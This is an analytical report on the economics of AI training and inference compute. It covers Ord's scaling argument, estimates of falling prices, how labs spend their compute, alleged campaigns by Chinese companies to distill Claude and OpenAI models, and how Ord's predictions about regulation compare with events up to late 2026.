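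Even then, more reinforcement learning can use less total compute than longer answers for a popular model. Let T be the training compute so far and S the compute for serving the model over its lifetime. Ten times as much reinforcement learning brings the total to 5.5T + S, while answers three times as long bring it to T + 3S. The first total is smaller if S is more than 2.25 times T.

Ord sees little room to scale reinforcement learning much further. Each numbered GPT model, up to GPT-4, used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. At the exchange rate Ord took from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson, matching that step takes about 1,000 times as much inference. By his rule, it would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. He estimates that developers had already scaled reinforcement learning by about that factor by late 2025, while at most doubling the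 total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million. He expected 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning to bring another jump or two in reasoning ability, after which further gains from compute would have to come mainly from longer reasoning. In his October 2025 text, he had allowed for only one more jump, from a tenfold increase.

### Epoch AI's objections

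Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs. It also agrees that more inference often seems more efficient than more reinforcement learning on tasks a model can already solve with enough tokens. But it treats the factor of 10,000 with caution.

One objection is that Ord estimated the slopes from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes had no numbers, because OpenAI had removed them. The November 2025 version of Ord's paper reproduces a later copy of the charts with relative compute marked, which confirms that both axes cover a factor of about 100. This only partly answers the objection, because the absolute amounts remain unknown and there are still few points.

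The more important objection is that better algorithms can change the slope. In a study by Khatri and colleagues that Epoch AI cites, an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in compute. If OpenAI's slope doubled, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would be worth about as much as a tenfold increase in inference, and Ord's figure of 10,000 would fall to about 100. Khatri and colleagues used far less compute than OpenAI did for o1 and o3, so their result shows only that the slope depends heavily on the method. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning more efficient while it was a small part of the training cost. Methods have probably improved since, largely through better and more varied training tasks.

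Epoch AI also argues from the cost of using the models. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million. The cost fell only to about a third, which implies that each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold fall in a year, at the lower end of Epoch AI's rough general estimate of 5 to 10 times a year.

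On the more optimistic figure, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Cheaper chips, more efficient software for running models, more concise reasoning, and distillation into smaller models could all bring the cost down. Epoch AI warns that the fall may slow, because very small models may not work well as general agents. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so benchmark data may exaggerate the savings.

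### The best result and last year's result

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured prices more systematically. They recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive and multiplied the prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to estimate the cost of running the whole test. The data run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how this cost changed over time for models with the same score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

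The cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and produced more output. The estimates are most reliable for GPQA Diamond, with 93 models, and least reliable for SWE-bench Verified, with 19.

If the best available result costs $100 this year and the cost of a given result falls fivefold a year, the same result will cost $20 next year and $4 the year after. If the cost of the best result also triples each year, the new best will cost $300 and then $900. A company whose task stays the same will pay less each year, while one that always wants the strongest model will pay more. Epoch AI is mainly concerned with the first company and Ord with the second, so their claims about costs are compatible.

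Frontier models may cost more partly because they do longer tasks. Redwood Research estimates that leading models cost about 3% as much as human labour on tasks they complete with a 50% success rate, and that this ratio has not risen as the models have improved.

Gundlach and colleagues also asked how much of the progress in scores went along with higher spending. They estimated how quickly scores improved over time, both with and without holding the cost of the test fixed. Holding cost fixed cut the estimated rate of improvement by about half on GPQA Diamond, but changed it much less on the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

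This result may be compatible with Ord's finding that longer reasoning contributed most on the mock AIME. Ord compared one reasoning model with its presumed predecessor, whereas Gundlach and colleagues followed many models over a year and a half. Longer traces may have produced most of the initial jump, and better training may then have let newer models reach similar scores at lower cost. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may explain why spending mattered less on these two benchmarks. However, their method measures association, and models that are more expensive to run often also differ in training.

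### Why estimates of falling prices differ

Later estimates of the fall in prices range from less than twofold to thirteenfold a year. Epoch AI reported the highest estimate in September 2026. It is based on the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance since 2023, using any model, reasoning setting or token budget.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index from 21,024 list prices and a capability scale based on many benchmarks. It estimates what a given level of capability cost each month. An index that tracked the price of each existing model would miss most of the improvement, because companies usually introduce a better model at about the price of the one it surpasses. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at equal capability fell by about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7. The estimated annual fall ranges from 29% to 59%, depending on the statistical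 treatment and the choice of benchmarks.

The choice of benchmarks matters because some may have leaked into training data. Zhu removed six that showed signs of this. The ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated fall in price became smaller in most versions of the analysis because the gaps between models on the capability scale had changed.

Users care more about the price of a finished task than about the price of a token. The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, included a result on task prices, but the November revision withdraws it. The token counts came from a single round of measurements in July or August 2026, which Zhu applied to all the earlier months. Two of the three resulting series rise and one falls, but all are too uncertain to show the direction of change. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's thirteenfold estimate, so they neither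 support nor contradict it.

| Source | What it measures | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest way to reach a given performance | Since 2023 | 13 times cheaper |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given benchmark score | April 2024 – November 2025 | 5–10 times cheaper |
| Zhu | List price per token at equal capability | January 2025 – July 2026 | 1.7 times cheaper |
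| Zhu | Price per completed task | April 2025 – July 2026 | Direction unclear |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running the leading models | April 2024 – November 2025 | 3–18 times more expensive |

The first two estimates follow the best offers on the market, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of listed models, many of which are poor value. The index also leaves out any savings from models using fewer tokens. A buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears can therefore save much more than the index shows.

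### A cheaper successor

A lower price reveals little about its cause, as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5, show. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic said in its October 2026 share prospectus that a task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5. The company attributed this to "a combination of a lower price and improved efficiency" and said it had not reduced its profit margins.

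If margins stayed the same, Anthropic's cost per task must have fallen by about as much as the customer's. The newer model may generate fewer tokens, have fewer active parameters, or run on better chips or software. Anthropic may have trained it on output from a larger model, but does not mention distillation in its explanation. The 40% figure comes from Anthropic, and it does not show how the two models compare on tasks where both use the same number of tokens.

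Margins are not always so steady. Anthropic had 12% of its revenue left after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2025, and 85% a year later. Its revenue per dollar spent on serving rose sixfold, from about $1.14 to $6.84. Some of this may reflect a different mix of products and customers, but Anthropic's prices could have fallen much further if the company had kept its earlier margin. For the market as a whole, by contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices in their 2024–2025 data fell somewhat faster for closed models than for open ones, which they took as a sign that competition was reducing profits.

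They tried to remove the effect of profit margins by looking only at open models, which any company can host, and then adjusted for cheaper hardware. Prices still fell threefold per year, which they attribute to better algorithms in a broad sense, including distillation, better training data and more efficient network designs. Even their most careful estimate therefore can't show how much of the saving came from training on the outputs of compute-heavy inference.

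### Progress in 2026

Ord concluded in October 2025 that computing power would drive less progress than many people expected, and that timelines for advanced AI should lengthen. He has since said that he expected progress to slow appreciably only from 2027, so results from 2026 are a weak test of his forecast.

Released models show no obvious slowdown in capability growth. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It scored 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. By mid-November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 led the index. Epoch AI changed its statistical method in between, so scores from before and after may not be directly comparable. AISI's measurements of cybersecurity ability also show no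 slowdown, with time horizons growing faster among the past year's models than before, even at a fixed token budget.

High index scores don't guarantee equally good practical work. Epoch AI also gave six models, including the two leaders, real tasks from its own staff's work, and none of the models met the standard it expects of an employee.

Continued progress on an index is also compatible with Ord's account. He expected longer reasoning to keep producing gains at a rising cost, and an index that ignores cost would record those gains in full. A larger base model, more reinforcement learning, better algorithms or more tokens per question could each produce the same increase. A February 2026 reply to Ord's essay makes a similar point about his comparisons, since the underlying model, its later training and the test settings can all change between releases.

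Separating these causes would require scores for successive models at the same token budgets and the amount of compute used in each stage of their training. Evaluators can measure the scores, but only the developers know how much compute they used.

### How laboratories divide their compute

Company accounts give some idea of how spending is split between developing models and serving them. The figures below are in millions of dollars. Anthropic's figures for the first halves of 2025 and 2026 come from the prospectus, as analysed by Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI compiled the others, using press reports for Anthropic's full year and listing documents for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

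| Company and period | Research and development | Serving users | Share for serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | at least 1,200 | at most 1,140 | at most 49% |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 40% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | at least 5,930 | at most 3,020 | at most 34% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 142 | 38 | 21% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 183 | 9 | 5% |

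In the prospectus rows, serving includes free access to Claude, which Tom's Hardware had to estimate. Paying customers alone accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives the same totals, $8.95 billion for that half and $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025. Spending has kept rising quickly, and Epoch AI puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

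Only estimates of OpenAI's compute spending are available. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, summarises an Epoch AI analysis that put the company's 2024 compute spending at about $5 billion for research and development and $2 billion for inference. Most of the research and development money was probably spent on experiments and unreleased models.

This helps to explain an apparent conflict with Ord, who writes that leading developers already spend more on deploying their models than on training them. In all five rows of the table, research and development costs more than serving. But Ord compares the cost of serving a model with the cost of training that same model, while research budgets also cover failed experiments, unreleased models and work on successors. So both could be true, although the published accounts don't confirm Ord's claim.

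For the same reason, the table does not show whether a developer's split between training and inference is optimal under Epoch AI's cost model, which covers a single system and all its expected use. Anthropic also says that customer demand exceeds its available compute, so the share for serving partly reflects a shortage of chips.

The accounts also don't separate the two uses of inference compute. "Research and development" includes pre-training, weight updates in reinforcement learning, and the rollouts and synthetic data that count as inference-during-training. At Anthropic it also includes Claude's work for the company's own staff, which counts as inference-at-deployment. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' internal use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

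A few developers have revealed something about how they split training compute between pre-training and post-training. DeepSeek's published figures imply that R1's post-training took about 6% as many GPU-hours as the pre-training of its base model. Half a year after R1's release, xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested that reinforcement learning used roughly as much compute as pre-training. Neither company said how much of the reinforcement learning compute went to generating rollouts and how much to learning from them.

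## Reports of unauthorised distillation between companies

A company that sells its model's answers also sells possible training data, because a customer can fine-tune another model on them. When a customer does this, the seller's inference-at-deployment also serves as the customer's inference-during-training, using a model that someone else paid to develop.

The price of an answer covers the cost of running the model and a tiny part of the cost of training it. A competitor that collects millions of answers can gain some of the model's ability without repeating the pre-training and reinforcement learning that produced it. Commercial terms of service have long forbidden this, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay by a developer of the open model Olmo 3.

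A competitor can also use the model to create tasks for reinforcement learning, or to grade attempts by the competitor's own model. But commercial services don't reveal the full token probabilities, so an outsider has to train on the text alone and can't use on-policy distillation.

### Why developers hide reasoning traces

The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, from which a student model learns almost nothing about how to solve the next problem, while the reasoning trace contains the whole method. In the STaR experiments, training on reasoning worked better than training on answers alone.

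The Indian Express reports that companies hide the reasoning traces of their closed models to prevent others from training on them. According to Interconnects, this is probably why Google stopped showing Gemini's traces, after researchers had used them in prominent early work on reasoning. OpenAI also argues for protecting traces because a model trained on extracted reasoning would not keep the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the output users see.

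Users who see only a summary of a model's reasoning lose a way to check its work. If the model makes a mistake early in a 30,000-token calculation, they may be unable to find the faulty step, or even notice that there is one. Outside researchers can't study how the model reached its answer. Customers who want to train a small model for a narrow task lose the best training examples, even if they don't intend to compete with the seller.

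### The allegations

Companies have complained of unauthorised distillation since at least early 2025, when OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using output from OpenAI's models to build R1. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. On the same day, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* describes both complaints.

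Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, alleged that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had conducted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had used resellers to get around this. According to Anthropic, MiniMax and Moonshot mainly sought examples of programming and tool use, while DeepSeek's much smaller campaign included using Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

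Anthropic's later figures were larger. In June it wrote to US senators and White House officials about Alibaba, whose Qwen laboratory makes many of the open models used in distillation research. Anthropic alleged nearly 29 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). In a threat report on 10 September, Anthropic raised the figure for Alibaba and added figures for other companies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists them.

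| Date of Anthropic's claim | Company accused | Period | Alleged exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2026 | DeepSeek | not given | over 150,000 |
| 23 February 2026 | Moonshot | not given | over 3.4 million |
| 23 February 2026 | MiniMax | not given | over 13 million |
| 24 June 2026 (reported) | Alibaba | April–June | nearly 29 million |
| 10 September 2026 | Alibaba | May–July | over 151 million |
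| 10 September 2026 | Moonshot | May–July | over 23 million |
| 10 September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| 10 September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | June–July | over 3.4 million |

The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. The June letter's figures work out to about 1,200 exchanges per account, while those in the September report, which mentions some 3,500 accounts, work out to about 43,000 per account. The two counts may cover different groups of accounts.

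Some of the exchanges had another purpose besides training. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, including nearly 300,000 in one ten-day period, and presented Claude's answers to them as coming from its own model, Kimi. Anthropic made a similar claim about DeepSeek. It also said that Alibaba had used Claude to help build training software and to do research on model design.

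OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. From 1 July, it had noticed attempts to extract hidden reasoning, including 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the company linked more than 15,000 users to the same pattern and had stopped the activity by 28 July. It attributed a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether everyone involved belonged to a single group.

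OpenAI reported 16,000 requests, far fewer than the millions Anthropic reported, but they targeted the most valuable text, the reasoning traces. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 traces to train s1. OpenAI did not say how many of the attempts succeeded.

### The replies

In July, Moonshot denied that it had created Kimi K3, its latest open-weight model, by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports both statements. The denial predates the September accusations and concerns how Moonshot made one model, so it doesn't address whether people at the company collected data.

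China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 9 September, a day after US agencies named six Chinese companies in a public warning. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said the accusations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. When Anthropic renewed its complaint about Z.ai in October, Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

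### How much text 16 million exchanges contain

Anthropic counted exchanges, but published training sets are usually measured in examples or tokens. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, 16 million exchanges would contain 160 to 400 billion tokens.

The amount of useful text may be much smaller, because most of the tokens in an agent's call can be history repeated from earlier calls. If an exchange means one such call and the model writes 500 tokens in each, the total falls to 8 billion tokens.

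DeepSeek trained R1's students on about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens if they averaged 5,000 each. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens. The comparison is as follows:

| Tokens per exchange | Total for 16 million exchanges | Relative to R1's students | Relative to Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 billion | 2 times | 0.4 times |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | 40 times | 8 times |
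| 25,000 | 400 billion | 100 times | 20 times |

Even the lowest estimate is enough for a serious distillation project if most of the text was usable, but the exchanges were split unevenly between the companies. MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of them and DeepSeek for less than 1%. Interconnects considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for a leading model. They are still 150 times the size of the s1 training set, so they could matter for one narrow skill, but s1 was a modest project that built on a capable open model.

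Under the essay's assumptions, the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, far more than any fine-tuning set described here. A developer would probably keep only a small part of those tokens.

### What the evidence can establish

Anthropic said it had attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and information from other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and some led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Such evidence can help show who collected the data, but outsiders have only Anthropic's description of it. OpenAI published less. It gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to share more "for security reasons" (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*).

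The resellers make it harder to attribute distillation and to count the requests involved. According to Anthropic, one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. An investigator has to separate the two, and a mistake could add ordinary customers' requests to the total or leave out some of the distillation requests.

Account records are also weaker evidence of how the text was used afterwards. The evidence on this point is strongest for MiniMax, because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and the timing matched the company's public plans. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic went further in Alibaba's case and said that the collected reasoning became fine-tuning data for three versions of Qwen. Usage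 records could show that only if the purpose was clear from the requests.

Researchers can instead look for traces of a teacher in the finished model. A team from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute, the research organisation MATS and the security company Snyk compared open models with closed ones on 90 questions. For some prompts, Kimi K3's output closely resembled the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Indian Express. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines, showed no such resemblance to Claude.

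These two comparisons make it less likely that all good reasoning models end up sounding alike. But Kimi K3 could have picked up the style indirectly, from text by Claude that others had posted online or from a third model trained on such text. The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". A lack of resemblance doesn't rule out distillation either, since a developer can use a teacher model to grade answers or invent tasks without copying its style.

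Even proof that a company trained on Claude's answers would not show how much it gained from them. Measuring the gain would require training the same model with and without the answers and comparing the results. OpenAI made a similar comparison with its own student models to study what exact reasoning adds to summaries, but only the accused companies could run this test on their models.

Opinions differ widely on how much distillation has contributed to the Chinese laboratories' progress. Anthropic claims that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Just Security similarly argues that engineering alone did not produce China's apparent gains in efficiency. Interconnects doubts that distillation is a crucial factor. It points out that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the developer's own model must generate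 the attempts, and that the Chinese companies' published research shows they do this very well. A stronger teacher can also make a student worse, as Ko and colleagues found with Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning.

The essay's position seems closer to the experimental evidence for models at the frontier, but on that view distillation can still bring large gains in skills for which a company has no training programme. A company whose models were strong at mathematics but weak at tool use might gain a great deal from 13 million examples of tool use.

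### The dispute over restriction

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that a copied model loses the original's safeguards. This is plausible because a student model learns what its examples contain, and solutions to programming problems will include few refusals. The copying company would have to add its own safety training, which others could remove if it published the weights. However, a company that trains a model by itself can also neglect safety. The argument is strongest for dangerous abilities that the copying company could not soon have developed on its own.

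The secret forwarding of requests, if it happened, also harmed other people. Anthropic said some of the forwarded exchanges contained sensitive information from individuals, multinational companies and people linked to governments.

The other main argument is that developers have less reason to invest in research and development if a rival can get much of the benefit for less than 1% of the cost. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Fable model. At that price, 160 to 400 billion tokens would cost $8–20 million, while Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development in 2025. The comparison overstates the saving, though, because the $4.1 billion also funded many abilities the rival didn't copy, and the rival still has to build a good model of its own.

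Critics of restriction reply that nearly everyone in the field trains on other models' output. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", but objects to competitors using it without permission. Interconnects counts training on almost any text from a model one doesn't own as distillation. Distillation is also a way to get computing power without buying chips, which helps universities and small companies as much as it helps Chinese laboratories. Academics once worried about breaking the terms of service, but Interconnects reports no known action against smaller developers.

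Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the practice in a post in August 2026. He called distillation "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works" and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage, The Indian Express reports. Developers who build on open models routinely train them on the output of better models, and a broad ban could affect these developers more than a large company with many ways to get data. Meta has an interest in the matter because it publishes open models and has often had to catch up with closed ones.

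His argument applies to distillation in general, whereas the allegations also involve false accounts and evasion of regional limits. A government could punish the use of false accounts without restricting distillation. Such a penalty would not cover a competitor that used genuine accounts and broke only the terms of service, although the investment argument applies equally to that competitor.

The accusers' own use of copyrighted work weakens their appeal to fairness. Computer Weekly reported that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faced 12 copyright cases in New York. Anthropic has argued that training on copyrighted works is fair use because it transforms them and does not prevent the sale of the originals. One possible difference is that a distilled model competes directly with its teacher,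 but many authors say that AI-written text competes directly with their books. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their conduct differed from the Chinese companies' conduct and had received no answer when it published. None of this affects the argument about safeguards, which does not depend on who owned the text.

### The claimed effect of defences

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed, on early evidence, that new protections had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. The company had separated reasoning more strictly between accounts and conversations, added filters for suspicious requests and banned tens of thousands of accounts. OpenAI responded to the July campaign by banning or restricting fraudulent accounts and strengthening its protections for hidden reasoning, The Tribune reports.

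Anthropic itself measured the reduction. A company can count only the extraction it detects, so a lower count may partly reflect collectors who are better hidden. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that Anthropic's results come from internal evaluations and that the company doesn't know how long the protections will hold against new techniques.

A reduction of this size could also leave a useful amount of data. Cutting the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba by 90% would leave 15 million, about as many as in all the February allegations combined. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train R1's student models. The protections mainly cover hidden reasoning, but OpenAI's study found that student models learn a good deal from what users can see.

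Safeguards against distillation also affect ordinary customers. Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, which could still mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests per million. Several developers had to change their software to work with the new limits. Clubic reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when Claude wrote no answer, to make repeated extraction attempts more expensive. Legitimate customers may therefore have to pay for requests that were blocked by mistake.

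## Predictions about regulation, access and security, compared with events

In February 2025, Ord predicted what would follow if most additional compute went into inference at deployment, or into inference during training. He expected developers to do both, so both sets of predictions can come true. The last column compares each prediction with events up to late November 2026.

| Main use of compute | Prediction | Reasoning | Result so far |
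|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Fewer copies of a new model run at once | Each copy takes up more chips | Undecided |
| Deployment | The first human-level systems cost more to run | Ten times the inference can cost up to ten times as much | Contradicted |
| Deployment | Stolen weights are worth less | The thief must still pay for inference | Undecided |
| Deployment | Open-weight models matter less | Their users must pay for inference too | Contradicted |
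| Deployment | Richer users get better answers | More spending improves results | Supported |
| Deployment | Serving customers costs more relative to development | The cost recurs with every answer | Contradicted at Anthropic |
| Deployment | Huge data centres matter less | Inference can run at many sites | Undecided |
| Deployment | Training-compute thresholds work less well | Inference can make up for less training | Supported |
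| Training | Outsiders know less about the best models | Models can improve before release | Partly supported |
| Training | Progress may speed up | Each model helps to train a better one | Undecided |

Ord softened several predictions in October 2025. He now wrote that stolen and open weights would lose only some of their value, and that inference would "complicate" the use of compute thresholds, whereas earlier he had written about inference breaking it. He added that regulators don't need to abandon thresholds, because heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference and will probably remain the most capable.

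He added an exception about misuse, because someone who needs only a few answers, for example about how to obtain a biological weapon, can afford a lot of inference for each one. That extra inference makes more models dangerous, including stolen and open ones.

### Copies, costs and access

A company can run a newly trained model on the chips it used for training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that those chips could run "millions" of copies. Ord reasoned that if every task takes 100 times as much inference, the company can do only 1% as many tasks on the day the model is ready. Companies don't publish such counts. Anthropic says that demand exceeds its compute, but more customers could explain this as easily as longer answers. Any reduction is likely to be temporary. If the cost of a given result falls 5- to 10-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, a hundredfold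 increase in cost disappears within two to three years.

Ord thought the first systems to match human workers might cost more than those workers, which would give researchers time to study the systems before they transformed the economy. So far, leading models have cost far less than people on the tasks they can do, about 3% as much by Redwood Research's estimate. The prediction could still hold for the hardest tasks models can do, where most of the money goes to failed attempts, as it did with the Erdős problems.

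The prediction about unequal access has held up best. By early 2025, OpenAI was charging ten times as much for the version of its models that used the most inference. Spending also affects what a user can achieve with a single model, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the Erdős problems showed. But as prices fall, poorer users can afford the same capabilities sooner.

Ord expected AI companies to become less like software companies, which pay a lot for development and little for each additional customer. He thought this might leave more room for small competitors. Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Its serving costs have fallen sharply as a share of revenue and have grown more slowly than its research and development costs. Anthropic is only one company, though, and its margins don't show whether small competitors have more room.

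### Stolen and open weights

The value of stolen weights depends on how much the thief wants to use them. Take the example model with 10¹¹ parameters, which needed 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training. A thief avoids the pre-training but not the inference:

| Planned use | Inference compute (FLOP) | Share of total compute saved by theft |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion answers of 10,000 tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ | 50% |
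| 3 billion answers of 1 million tokens | 6 × 10²⁶ | 1% |
| 100 answers of 1 million tokens | 2 × 10¹⁹ | over 99.99% |

A thief who wants to run a large commercial service therefore gains much less when answers are long, as Ord argued. If the thief wants only a hundred answers, stealing the weights saves almost the whole cost, however long the answers are. Public evidence doesn't show whether theft has become less attractive. American companies reported distillation campaigns aimed at answers and reasoning traces, but a competitor without access to the weights would have had to collect those anyway.

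Open weights have not become less important. One measure is the open-weight lag, the time before a freely downloadable model matches the best closed one. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI announced o1, and R1 matched o1's reported performance. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), Kimi K3 was slightly less capable than the leading American models but delivered similar results much more cheaply. These two cases don't establish a trend. Comparing scores can also understate the lag if the open model needs far more tokens to reach the same score.

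The prediction probably failed because Ord compared an open model that needs a lot of inference with an equally capable one that gets all its capability from pre-training. In practice, users choose between open and closed reasoning models, and both need a lot of inference. Any hosting company can run the open one and compete on price, so its users don't need their own chips.

### Data centres and chip controls

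Pre-training works best with all the chips in one place, but inference can be split across sites that each answer different requests. Ord concluded that governments would lose some influence over AI companies, since they could no longer offer quick approval of huge power plants in return for cooperation. In October he added that monitoring of large data centres, identity checks on customers and controls on chip exports would become less effective. Companies seldom disclose where they run inference, so it is hard to tell how far it has spread.

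The US government has tried to close one of these gaps. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* describes an interim rule of 16 November 2026 that requires suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is equivalent to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Frontier pre-training takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so the rule also covers much smaller operations, which Ord's argument suggests is necessary.

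But controls on compute still seem to matter. Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases, and it expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

### Models that outsiders cannot see

If the extra inference goes into training, a company can greatly improve its best model without anyone outside knowing. Ord worried that the public and lawmakers would then have no chance to try the model and adjust their views before its release. He proposed that companies disclose what their systems can currently do and their near-term plans for improving them.

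The evidence partly supports this prediction. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents grew very quickly in 2026, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public knowledge of internal systems as especially limited. But the secrecy is not complete, since Epoch AI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on the Erdős problems.

Ord also suggested that iterated distillation and amplification could bring forward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). Progress has been rapid, but its cause remains unclear because no published experiment shows a language model improving round after round at a fixed token budget.

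### Ord's example and the legal thresholds

Ord's main example for regulators is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. At 20 training tokens per parameter, this model has about 9 × 10¹⁰ parameters. If an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, an answer with 10,000 times as much inference takes 10 million tokens and 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At $50 per million tokens, the price of Anthropic's Fable model, that answer would cost $500. This is too expensive for everyday questions, but someone who needs only a few answers could afford it.

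A factor of 10,000 is far beyond the range in which evidence supports the 0.7 rule. But the model needs much less extra inference to match one trained at a legal threshold. By the same rule, it needs about 27 times as much inference to match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the European Union, and about 720 times as much to match one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California and New York. For reasoning tasks, the rule seems reasonable at a factor of 27 but not at 720.

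DeepSeek-R1 is a real example. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, puts its training at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold. Long reasoning traces helped R1 match o1, but it learned to use them through reinforcement learning, so inference explains only part of its performance.

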